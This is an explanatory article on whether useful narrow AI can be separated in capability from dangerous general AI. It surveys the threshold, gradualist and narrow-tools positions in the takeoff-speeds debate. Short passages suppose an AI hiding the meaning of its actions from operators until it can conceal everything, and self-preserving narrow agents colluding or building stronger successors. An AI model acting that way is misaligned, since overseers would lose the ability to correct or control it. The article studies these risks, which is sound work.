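# Whether useful narrow AI and dangerous general AI can be separated in capability

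## What it means to separate useful AI from dangerous AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already write software, translate documents and predict the shapes of proteins, and many forecasters expect later systems to do much more of the work people now do. Many of them also fear that later systems will help attackers cause mass harm, or will act in ways nobody can stop. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about whether people can have the useful systems without the dangerous ones, either because the useful ones come first or because developers can build them without the harmful abilities. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, the order in which the abilities will arrive, and sometimes what the question is.

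### Narrow, general and near-general systems

A narrow system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, and its developers must retrain it for others. Chess programs are narrow, and so is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins fold. A narrow system can still be powerful. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building fully general autonomous AI, Aguirre (2025) writes that developers could probably train a narrow system to outperform people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task that people can do.

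A general system, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can learn or perform most of the cognitive tasks that people can. Writers differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Aguirre's "full" AGI must match or exceed top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, which, he notes, no single human can do.

Near-general systems, which lie between the two, handle a wide range of tasks but lack some abilities that a person has, so they cannot fully replace one. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, belong here. Aguirre considers it misleading to call them narrow, as some people have done on the grounds that their basic training consists of one task, predicting words. The training text includes legal argument, computer code, medical advice and much else, and a model can predict it well only by picking up many of the abilities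 that went into writing it. Developers then train the model further by rewarding good answers to many sorts of request, which broadens its abilities.

Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that the models were weak in continual learning (acquiring new skills after training), planning, self-awareness and originality. He thought that all of these abilities already existed at some level and that known techniques would probably improve them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), frontier systems, the most capable of the day, have since become more autonomous, general and intelligent. "Near-general" therefore covers a wide range of systems, and two of them may lack quite different abilities.

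The boundary of narrow AI is no clearer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the term "general-purpose AI" to many current models and distinguishes it from AGI. The term even covers a system that works only in structural biology, if the system performs enough distinct tasks there. A specialised model, meaning one trained or heavily adapted for a single field, may therefore count as narrow for one author and general-purpose for another.

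Breadth is only part of what makes a system risky. Aguirre describes AGI as combining high autonomy (independence of action), high generality and high intelligence. An agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, has more autonomy than a system that only returns answers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adopts this scheme and says that risk generally rises with each property. It rates AlphaFold high on intelligence within protein folding but low on autonomy and generality.

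A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable mass harm or loss of human control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) singles out highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. A system could have one of these capabilities and still not count as AGI under some definitions because, in the paper's example, it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. The paper therefore recommends that governments base policy on specific capabilities rather than on whether a system counts as AGI.

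### Three questions that people run together

Useful AI can be separated from dangerous AI if, as capabilities grow, systems become useful before they become dangerous. Many narrow systems meet this condition. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), observe that AI already exceeds people in various narrow domains, and judge such systems unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control. A narrow system for designing toxins could still do great harm if misused, however. The order is much less clear for near-general systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) allows that narrow economic capability may emerge before general autonomy, but also that dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion may precede AGI, however AGI is defined. The length of the safe and useful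 period also matters, because governments can do far less with three months than with ten years.

Useful and dangerous abilities may come from the same training. A person who learns to find faults in software learns to find the faults that an intruder would exploit, and the same may be true of a model trained on code. Aguirre notes that GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text and obtained many capabilities that they had neither predicted nor intended. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that general skills and long-term planning can also serve dangerous plans if a system's goals are not well aligned with human values. When both abilities come from the same training, a developer who trains a model for the useful one also produces the dangerous one.

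In engineering terms, separating useful AI from dangerous AI means keeping a system's useful abilities and leaving out its dangerous ones. One method is machine unlearning, in which developers suppress a finished model's abilities in a chosen high-risk field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that unlearning can make models safer at present but also prevents some good uses of the lost abilities, and that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice. Another method is to leave the ability out from the start. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a general system that is not an agent could write training data for a single, carefully chosen domain. Developers would then train a narrow system on that data, and it would have no expert knowledge of hacking or persuasion. They acknowledge that if the narrow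 systems are agents that try to preserve themselves, several with complementary skills might collude, or one might find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The same training might produce helpful coding assistants years before it produces systems that can break into well-defended networks, which would leave a safe range even though the abilities have a common source. Developers might also be able to suppress an ability that their training unavoidably creates. But a safe range that lasts for years offers no lasting protection if dangerous abilities follow and nobody can remove them. And even if one careful developer can leave an ability out, a rival may prefer to keep it.

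### A job with 20 steps

The value of a near-general system depends heavily on what happens when it reaches a task it can't do. Suppose a job has 20 steps of equal length and is worth nothing until all of them are complete, and a system can do 19.

If no person can do the remaining step, the system is worth nothing. This could be because nobody understands the 19 finished steps well enough to continue from them, or because the work has to run faster than a person can follow. If a person does the remaining step, the system saves at most 95% of the labour, and one worker can produce at most 20 times as much. If checking the system's output takes the worker as long as doing the remaining step, the system saves only 90% of the labour and the worker produces ten times as much. If the remaining step always took a quarter of the total time, the saving is 75% and output rises fourfold.

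| Steps the system can do | Labour saved if a person does the rest | Output per worker | Value if nobody can do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 times | None |
| 15 | 75% | 4 times | None |
| 18 | 90% | 10 times | None |
| 19 | 95% | 20 times | None |
| 20 | 100% | No worker needed | Full |

Even when a person does the steps the AI can't, progress looks smooth if measured by labour saved and steep if measured by output per worker. Each additional step the AI can do saves the same 5% of the original labour, but output per worker doubles between 18 steps and 19, and at 20 the number of available workers no longer limits production. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether it shows a jump.

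The same arithmetic applies to harmful tasks, so a system that can do only part of the work can be dangerous with some users and harmless with others. If a system can do 19 of the 20 steps in an attack, it is useless to a novice who cannot do the remaining step, but an expert who can do it may be able to carry out many more attacks than before.

The steps of a job are different from the ingredients of a design, though writers have used similar numbers for both. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a transcript of written exchanges between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In it, Yudkowsky denies that an earlier system with "19 out of 20 critical insights" must have 95% of the later system's intelligence. A system missing one insight might be unable to do a single step of the job, or nearly all of them.

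### Why the answer bears on who builds dangerous systems

If incomplete systems sell, their revenue pays for ever larger projects, and rivals have reason to stay close behind the leader. Christiano argues that if a developer can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much for an AI that could "merely" transform it, because of the profits to be made in the meantime. The economist Robin Hanson reached a related conclusion in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, which appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He argued that where many developers serve real customers, follow common standards and share content, the whole industry might grow very quickly, but it is hard to imagine one project becoming vastly more advanced than the others. Scott Alexander,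 in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, adds that governments would see the change coming and could test systems slightly below the human level, although the outcome would then depend on competition among many parties, with no one in control. Revenue could also reduce the number of competitors, since it may pay for projects so large that only a handful of companies can attempt them.

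If incomplete systems do not sell, a small group could build the first complete system with little warning. Hanson imagined such a group, a firm called UberTool, to question whether it was plausible. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries at once. Yudkowsky takes the possibility seriously and expects the decisive system to be a research prototype well ahead of anything on the market. Alexander writes that in such a world most people would still expect transformative AI to be thirty years away, researchers would have to finish their safety work without trial and error, and whoever had the first system would completely control the process. But if the last step needed an enormous amount of computing power, it would be out of reach for most groups, even if earlier systems had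 earned little.

### How the debate developed

In blog posts in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson stressed the thousands of small insights that accumulate among the makers and users of tools, while Yudkowsky stressed the difference that a better design of mind can make. In 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation most closely associated with Yudkowsky's position. Both calculate the best action, but an agent executes it, while a tool shows it to the user, as Google Maps does with a route. Karnofsky thought that an AGI running as a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer. In February 2018 Christiano restated the case for gradual change in his essay "Takeoff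 speeds", predicting that world output will double over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021, and the two still disagreed after the conversation that followed. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Most of the field now holds one of three views. Yudkowsky defends the threshold view, that nearly complete general systems are worth little and the last step brings most of the power. Christiano holds the gradualist view, that slightly worse systems come first, are nearly as valuable, and spread before the dangerous ones exist. Hanson held a different form of this view earlier. Aguirre, a recent advocate of the narrow-tools view, argues that limited systems can deliver most of the benefits, so nobody needs to build fully general autonomous agents.

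## The view that the last missing piece makes most of the difference

Yudkowsky made much of the case for the threshold view in his 2021 commentary on Christiano's essay. He more or less accepts that slightly worse systems will come before an incredibly intelligent one, but denies that they must change the world almost as much. Better technology has to produce better thinking, which then has to affect the world, and he argues that a sudden jump can occur at either step even while the technology improves smoothly (Yudkowsky and Christiano).

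He can imagine earlier systems making a lot of money, for example if a company sold superhuman translation for six months before the decisive system arrived. But he denies that such a product would be nearly as powerful as the decisive system, or that the profits would change the final outcome.

### Nearly all the ideas, little of the effect

One of Yudkowsky's examples is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI if one counts everything that went into it, including the chips and matrix multiplication, yet it broke the trend in how well programs played Go. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aircraft that flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. He also knows of no cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

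Extra ability may also make no difference until it passes a threshold set by the outside world. An AI that could conceal 95% of what its actions meant would still be caught by its operators, so it would have reason to wait. A slightly more skilled AI that could conceal everything would not have that reason, so it would behave completely differently.

Christiano disputes the Go example. He says individual programmers wrote the best Go programs until DeepMind, a large laboratory with a far bigger budget, took an interest. He estimates that the jump equalled a few years of ordinary progress, and he does not expect a similar jump in a field where companies have already spent heavily.

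AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a wider search for jumps, meaning single advances in a technology worth more than about ten years of earlier progress. They seem to be rare, and the research group had verified around five. The paper also gives a reason why jumps in value for money should be rarer than jumps in technical performance. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, gunmakers would spend heavily to reach that speed, even if such a gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. Bullet speed might jump, but the higher price would offset most of the gain for buyers. Nuclear weapons may fit the pattern, since explosive power per unit of weight jumped but value for money did not obviously do so.

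The count leaves out the cases Yudkowsky has in mind, where a measure goes from nothing to something, as with the first powered flight. AI Impacts replies that if a first of this kind matters, some older and broader measure should jump too. The first aeroplane flew neither far nor fast, so it did little to lower the cost of travel. The reasoning about guns works only if the gunmakers know in advance that 500 metres per second is the speed to aim for, and Yudkowsky doubts that AI developers will know which path leads to AGI.

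### People and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Chimpanzees don't drive cars, even with ten times the human accident rate, although driving mostly involves seeing and steering.

Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping hand axes, carrying water and outwitting other people, yet those same brains later designed nuclear plants. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it cannot have added very many between the chimpanzee's level and ours. Yudkowsky reasons that if so few genetic changes brought so many abilities, some small changes to a mind's design must make it capable in many fields at once, and an AI researcher could come across such a change.

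Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. Selection improves the trait it selects for fairly steadily, while other traits can change abruptly. Developers will select for usefulness at every stage, so he expects it to rise much more evenly in AI than it did among apes. If general ability is very valuable, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, and the first general systems will be weaker than people.

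AI Impacts takes the same objection further. Evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and it is unclear that people are disproportionately better at that than earlier hominids were. If someone had been selecting for the things people now excel at, they could probably have produced human-like but somewhat less capable animals with chimpanzee-sized brains. The group also questions whether individual intelligence explains human success. Language lets people share inventions, so human groups may be far ahead of ape groups even if individual people are not as far ahead of individual apes.

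*Continuing the takeoffs debate* separates Christiano's reply into a claim about the past and a claim about the future. The first is that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had always selected for the ability to absorb other people's knowledge and build on it. The second is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will keep selecting for whatever makes their systems more capable. A reader commenting on the paper accepts that simple changes might well have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, but asks why developers would overlook the corresponding changes to an AI. Culture brought no immediate gain in fitness, so evolution did not select for it, whereas developers want useful systems.

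Yudkowsky concedes that the path to generality should look somewhat different when people are aiming for it. He also thinks that gradient descent, the training method that gradually adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, has already produced systems that are broader than an animal at a similar stage, though shallower. But he complains that Christiano has only given a reason to distrust the one precedent, and has treated a smooth rise in usefulness as the default without showing that it will happen.

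Yudkowsky adds that what a selection process rewards cannot change which designs are possible. If a small alteration turned a brain that could make hand axes into one that could do nuclear physics, then such a change can make that much difference to a mind, whatever evolution was rewarding. Developers might miss the alteration for years while making steady money from shallower systems, but someone could still find it.

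This rejoinder makes a large jump credible, but it does not show that the jump will come before developers have obtained most of the benefits by other routes. The human record is ambiguous here. People with modern brains lived for most of their history without farms or writing, so accumulated knowledge must account for much of what people can do now. A language model starts with much of that knowledge because developers train it on human writing. It may therefore be useful with a worse "brain" than a person's, as Christiano expects. Yudkowsky answers that such a model has memorised shallow patterns, and in 2021 he thought it did not generalise much beyond the fields that supplied its data.

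Some writers draw a more specific lesson from evolution. Evolution slowly produced humans, who then gained new abilities through learning much faster than genetic change could have added them. Similarly, training might create a learner inside an AI that improves much faster than training alone could improve it. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the analogy fails because the jump in human abilities had causes specific to evolution.

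### Why prototypes would run ahead of products

Yudkowsky argues that near-general systems, though very capable, would not transform the economy first, because getting permission to do things is harder than working out how to do them. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting approval to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. Flawless machine translation would not change the laws on trade, migration and hiring. An AI that could build houses would be subject to the same rules that already stop people from building them.

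He therefore expects world output to stay on its usual trend until the decisive prototype appears. The company that builds it might be able to use the same technology for a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators could approve the car.

Christiano answers that better AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments may forbid this, but he thinks it unlikely that all of them will. Yudkowsky thinks governments are more alike than that, and points out that the whole developed world rejects open borders. He accepts that lightly regulated products are different, and says that if he had to bet on a sudden leap in income, he would choose something like Codex, OpenAI's then-new programming model. The earnings of such products since then are a better test of this argument than any evidence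 either man could cite in 2021.

The argument about permission does not depend on a threshold in intelligence. Even if ability rose smoothly inside the laboratories, slow approval would hide the rise from everyone outside until a system no longer needed anyone's approval. Someone who rejects the comparison with chimpanzees can therefore still accept that products are a poor guide to what the laboratories have. A threshold could also exist in a world with no regulation.

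### When one improvement leads to another

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could make the last step even larger. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied by comparing this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if its multiplication factor is 0.999 but grows exponentially if it is 1.001.

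Yudkowsky had explained the comparison earlier, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which described the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team assembled in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. Its multiplication factor, k, was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced by splitting atoms. The team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. After one more pull of twelve inches, k was 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

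The same arithmetic applies to research if improvements take the place of neutrons. Suppose each improvement to an AI system lets it find r more in the next round, on average, starting from one improvement. Successive rounds then bring 1, r, r², r³ improvements, and so on. If r is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total approaches 1/(1 − r), which is 1,000 improvements at r = 0.999. If r is 1.001, the rounds grow without limit, and after 10,000 of them a single round brings about 22,000 improvements.

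| Rounds | Total improvements if r = 0.999 | Total improvements if r = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | About 22 million |

An observer could hardly tell the two chains apart during the first hundred rounds. This favours Yudkowsky's view, because smooth progress would give little warning of which chain was running.

However, the model assumes that every improvement has the same value and that r stays constant, as if ideas never became harder to find. If each gain requires many times more effort than the last, r falls below 1 and the process stops. Yudkowsky himself describes this possibility, which he calls an "intelligence fizzle". He also describes a middle case in which k stays only slightly above 1, as it roughly has for the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually. He says he is not arguing by analogy. Unlike uranium bricks, an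 AI might find ways around an obstacle.

The model also doesn't specify how long a round takes. At r = 1.001, the size of a round doubles about every 693 rounds. If a round lasts a minute, the 10,000 rounds take a week. If each round requires a day of experiments, they take 27 years. Fermi's reactor was manageable for a similar reason. About 0.6% of its neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946, so the neutron level could grow only as these late neutrons emerged. Had k been 1.0006 without them, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A value above 1 guarantees growth, but sudden growth also requires short rounds or a value well above 1.

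The calculation also omits human researchers. Suppose they keep contributing improvements, and AI systems follow up each improvement, including their own, with r more on average. Each human contribution then yields 1/(1 − r) improvements in total, which is 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9 and 100 if r is 0.99. If r rises slowly, AI multiplies researchers' output many times over before it can sustain progress alone, which is close to what Christiano expects. For the last step to bring most of the power, a single advance would have to raise r from a modest value, perhaps 0.5, to above 1. Both views are compatible with the existence of a critical value, but they differ on how large the final move towards it will be.

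In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano also expects AI progress to become explosive eventually. At some point AI doubles the speed of AI research, and it might double it again six months later and again three months after that. But he asks why AI should overtake human researchers only once it can double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than earlier, when doubling them took a year. Yudkowsky answers that he cannot translate "roughly as fast as the humans" into his own terms, because he expects a series of strange prototypes with no common speed to measure. Christiano accepts one route to a sudden takeoff, in which people refuse to use AI for AI research, or are unable to, and then one day change their minds.

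AI Impacts argues more generally that feedback loops in which growth feeds growth are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate events. An AI loop could be an exception, but the group had seen no strong reason to expect that.

### A brain-like method that arrives nearly complete

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI modelled on the brain might behave, predicted in June 2025 an equally abrupt change that does not depend on self-improvement. He believes that language models will never become AGI, whatever their developers add to them, and expects AGI to come from a different learning method, close to the one the human brain uses. Once that method does anything impressive, he guesses, developers will need between 0 and 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in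 essentially every field. He expects this to take two years or less, and does not rule out a single training run that goes from the first impressive results to superintelligence within a week. He thinks the method is probably 5 to 25 years away, but says that nobody knows.

His main evidence is the brain. People have about 25,000 genes, which must specify the whole body as well as the brain, so the brain's learning method cannot be very complicated. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning system in which one small circuit repeats about 100 million times. Nobody knows how it works. The same design, without modification, was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets.

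Byrnes also thinks the way a brain-like system learns would leave little room for half-finished products. Language models quickly become useful by imitating human text, but in his view human knowledge then limits how far imitation can take them. A brain-like system would learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the work would be in getting it to a skilled person's level, and taking it well beyond that would need little more. Because language models are already successful, an early brain-like system would struggle to attract attention or money until it could do things they can't, and by then, he argues, it would be nearly finished.

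He thinks that training a human-level system from scratch might need only about one gaming graphics card, although researchers would probably use about ten data-centre chips to save time. He bases this guess on his reading of what the brain computes, and no working system supports it yet.

Critics who replied to him doubt that the method would be nearly complete when it first appeared. Its first versions would probably be inefficient, needing perhaps 1,000 times as much computation as a person's brain performs in a lifetime. A company with a large data centre could supply that much, and one critic estimates that it would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Simple ideas can also take a long time to develop. The same critic says a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet those models took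 many years of research.

The critics also expect developers to get useful results sooner by combining an immature brain-like method with language models or by giving it human examples. Byrnes doubts that this would help. He suggests that a person would understand less if a device in her head made her repeat whatever she heard. The critics answer that language models can apply skills learned from imitating text to new situations, so imitation need not be mere repetition.

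Go provides evidence for both sides. AlphaZero surpassed the best human players, but Go programs had already spent many years within the human range. One critic estimates that taking AlphaZero from a skilled player's level to a strongly superhuman one required 30 to 300 times more computation, a large increase for anyone short of chips. Byrnes compares today's language models to the older Go programs. The critic replies that those programs played quite well, so the comparison implies that language models will do a substantial share of human work before the new method overtakes them. The jump would still be sudden, but incomplete systems would be worth more than the view claims.

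One argument against this view is that evolution can keep only changes that help immediately. Each part of the brain's method must therefore have been useful when it appeared, so a partial copy might be useful too. One reader disagrees, because engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may leave a vital part until last, and their copy will not run until they add it.

Byrnes replies that if progress stays slow after the first impressive result, something must be holding it back, and he can't see what. His critics suggest efficiency, which developers of language models have raised over years through many separate improvements. In July 2026 he added that, to the extent that language models have improved in this way, this is because they rely on huge amounts of data and computation, and that a brain-like method would not.

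The human brain is proof that some learning method can do what Byrnes describes. It is much weaker evidence that a partly built version would be useless, and his forecast of a sudden change depends on that claim. The forecast also depends on language models stalling, which he thought would become clear quite soon.

A missing method may not be far off. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even if language models can never be AGI, the important question is how much of a new approach developers need. Its list of landmark discoveries includes modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design behind language models in 2017, chatbots trained with human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The gaps between these are seven, five and two years, which supports the idea that another discovery could come soon. The list is weaker support for an overnight change, because five years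 passed between the transformer and the chatbots.

### Small groups, few ideas and leaks

Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's view predicts extraordinary events at the end and nothing unusual beforehand, which makes it hard to say what would count against it. Yudkowsky did name some evidence that would. He said that 10% growth in a year, if AI had clearly caused it, would sound much more like Christiano's world than his own. Christiano also forecast that, before the decisive system, investment in AI research would reach trillions of dollars and AI revenue probably would too. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

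He also expects the decisive idea to be what the investor Peter Thiel calls a secret, something that people could find out but few know. If the path to AGI is a secret of this kind, one group could spend $1 billion on computing power for it before anyone else has spent $100 million. He again cites AlphaGo as a precedent. Companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of about 15 people with access to Google's chips was trying to build that kind of system. He admits that the path might instead lie within what everyone is already funding. In that case, as Christiano says, rivals investing hundreds of billions will be hard to beat.

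A small group in this sense may still need a very rich backer, but Byrnes expects that if a few chips are enough, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. Governments would gain little by monitoring every large data centre, because the work would happen elsewhere. The researchers he worries about most experiment with small models and publish their papers and code.

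A leak would also matter more than it does for an ordinary product. If competitors already have nineteen of the twenty ideas behind a system, and the twentieth brings most of its power, a leaked page of notes might be enough for them to catch up without stealing the trained model. How many people could use the idea depends on the cost of the computing power. If it costs $1 billion, a leak helps a few companies and governments, but if it costs only as much as a few chips, a leak helps almost anyone with the skill to follow the idea. Byrnes thinks the only way to slow down on purpose would be for one group, or a consortium, to be far ahead, keep its methods secret and use its lead for careful testing. He expects that to gain months at best.

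## The view that slightly worse systems come first and pay

Christiano doubts that any single idea will be worth that much to the people who have it. In "Takeoff speeds," he starts from the claims that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it earlier, and that a slightly worse version of a very capable AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. He thinks the history of technology fits these claims well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

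Christiano applies the same reasoning to the sudden events that Yudkowsky fears. If one system can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he argues in Yudkowsky and Christiano, then years earlier there was a system that could have done it in a month, and that system would have gained the power first. If an AI could win a war for its owner, somebody could have spent less on an earlier AI and gained enough military advantage to seize the later project. Yudkowsky answers that the military example assumes developers can control the most powerful systems they can build. Owners who did not trust a system would hold back its full abilities and gain far less power than the technology allowed.

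### A steady rise that overtakes people

Christiano expects AI to become gradually more useful in each field until it contributes as much as the people in it. How quickly it then surpasses them depends on how long AI takes to become twice as useful, which he guessed would be about a year rather than a few weeks. If the people in a field produce 100 units of work a year, and AI starts at about 6 and doubles every year, AI would roughly match them after four years and produce about twice as much as they do after five.

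| Year | People | AI | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6 | 106 | |
| 1 | 100 | 13 | 113 | 6% |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 11% |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 6 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 67% |

Growth in the field's total output rises from 6% to 67% a year even though AI improves at the same rate throughout, so a sharp rise in growth doesn't require a jump in the technology. The speed of the change depends heavily on the doubling time. If AI doubled every month, the table would cover six months instead of six years. Christiano reasons that progress around the crossing point should resemble progress shortly before it, unless research is expanding much faster by then.

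The example assumes that AI can contribute to a job before it can do all of it. Christiano thinks that by the time people leave a process altogether, they will be improving its output only modestly, so their departure will change little. Yudkowsky says this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how people stopped mattering in Go.

AI Impacts considers a related worry, that uneven skills could cause sudden jumps. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to drive everywhere, it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cycling might suddenly become safer when such cars become common. The group replies that such jumps should then happen whenever one process replaces another, but large ones are rare. Also, new technology can usually help people before it replaces them. A car that only warned its driver about bicycles would bring some of the benefit early.

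### A test based on world output

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano forecasts that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year. At 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which the modern world economy has never come near. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also gives a forecast that output will double over eight years before it first doubles in two, which requires growth of about 9% a year.

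He calls this "slow takeoff", although it means that AI transforms the world sooner, before anyone has a superintelligent system. Yudkowsky considers the word "sooner" disingenuous. The effects come sooner only relative to the date of superintelligence, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually put that date later, so they expect the large effects later as well.

The test depends on how fast growth accelerates as well as how smoothly. Suppose growth is 3% in an ordinary year and then triples every year, to 9%, 27%, 81% and 243%. Output multiplies by about 2.6 over the four years before the first one-year doubling, so Christiano's forecast comes true. If growth quadruples every year instead, to 12%, 48% and 192%, output rises by only about 76% in the four years before the 192% year, and the forecast fails even though growth accelerated just as regularly.

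The test also requires people to use the early systems widely for several years. If laboratories improve their systems quickly and the rest of the economy adopts them slowly, the four-year doubling of output may not happen, even if each system is only slightly better than the last.

### Thresholds and prices

AI Impacts' imaginary gun, which becomes a hundred times more useful when its bullets exceed 500 metres per second, shows how prices can smooth out a threshold. If an ordinary gun costs $100, makers can sell the fast gun as soon as they can produce it for a little under $10,000, because it then gives buyers slightly more for their money. Compared with an ordinary gun, it gives buyers twice the value per dollar when its price falls to $5,000, ten times at $1,000, and a hundred times at $100. Although bullet speed jumps all at once, value for money rises only as fast as production costs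 fall.

For AI, the equivalent of the price is largely the cost of computing. Christiano suggests measuring progress by how much computation a system needs for a given task. The first system to do a task usually needs a great deal of computation, and later systems need less. If general ability works like this, the first system that can do a scientist's job may cost more to run than the scientist, and employers will adopt it more widely as it gets cheaper. Yudkowsky said the measurement would be interesting but might not bear on anything important.

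AI Impacts uses similar reasoning against the idea that a sudden increase in hardware would produce a jump in ability. If larger computers brought outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous ones by the time they reached any given level of ability, so they would have little spare capacity left.

The group thinks copying does not change the conclusion either. A company that has trained one advanced system can run thousands of copies, which looks like a sudden increase in the world's supply of intelligence. But software companies can easily copy any program. When a new audio player spreads to millions of machines, it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Copying can therefore only enlarge a jump that has already happened. If human-level software appeared today, it might spread very fast, because nothing nearly as good is running on the world's computers now.

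This argument works only if spending more money can get developers past the threshold sooner. The gunmaker can pay for better steel and tighter machining, but nobody could have produced a nuclear explosion by spending more on gunpowder, whatever the explosion was worth. If general intelligence needs a method nobody has found, a high price brings the threshold closer only by encouraging people to look for that method.

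### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts had verified roughly five large jumps and knew of several other likely cases, but it had not finished its count. Computer chess in 2007 did not qualify because its jump equaled only a little over five years of earlier progress.

Five jumps would be a large share of 20 technologies but a small share of 2,000, and the group does not give the total. A reader of the 2021 debate estimated the share using 50 technologies that he considered a random enough sample. He judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had plausibly had a big jump, including aviation, nuclear technology, printing, radar and aluminium. He thought film, ceramics and the roller coaster probably had none.

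He relied on his own reading of each history, and some of his examples are weak. For example, he listed the transistor as a possible big jump because of a 1959 design that later made integrated circuits possible, but computations per dollar kept growing at almost the same rate when that design appeared. Another participant accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a jump at some point in a technology's history, but thought a jump just when AI becomes general was much less likely.

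Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the debate, started from about 5% and saw nothing about AI that should move him far from that figure. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought such counts were almost uninformative. He imagined an alien in 1800 warning that new physics would let people build bombs able to destroy cities. The power of those bombs would depend on the physics, and records of how boats and buildings had grown would not help anyone estimate it.

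Shah agreed that wholly new physics would be a reason to depart from the base rate. He asked what the equivalent was for AI, since he saw no reason to treat the human brain as different in kind from existing neural networks. The dispute about frequencies therefore depends on whether general intelligence needs something that today's methods lack.

Nuclear bombs and steam engines suggest that a technology is more likely to advance suddenly when its theory comes first. Physicists could calculate how a bomb would behave before anyone built one. Thomas Savery invented a commercial steam engine in 1698, but Sadi Carnot didn't work out the theory of how efficient such engines could be until 126 years later, and in between engineers improved them largely by trial and error. Developers of language models likewise learn what a larger model can do mostly by training it. This makes gradual progress more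 likely, though a theory of intelligence might change that.

### Many parts from many firms

Hanson reached the gradualist view in 2008 through a different argument. He thought a capable mind would depend mostly on having many separate pieces of competence, and much less on its overall design. Firms would specialise in different pieces and buy or copy the ones they lacked. If a system had 1,000 equally important pieces, a firm that doubled the quality of ten of them would improve the whole by about 1%. It could probably earn more by selling those ten than by keeping them and trying to make the other 990 itself.

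Yudkowsky thinks events have refuted this picture. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, picked up many skills from one training process, and no rival had anything 90% as good as AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind built it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who shares many of Christiano's conclusions, also thinks Hanson expected too many firms, with market shares too close to equal. He reads the data as showing that technology markets usually have a few leading firms, often with one clearly dominant.

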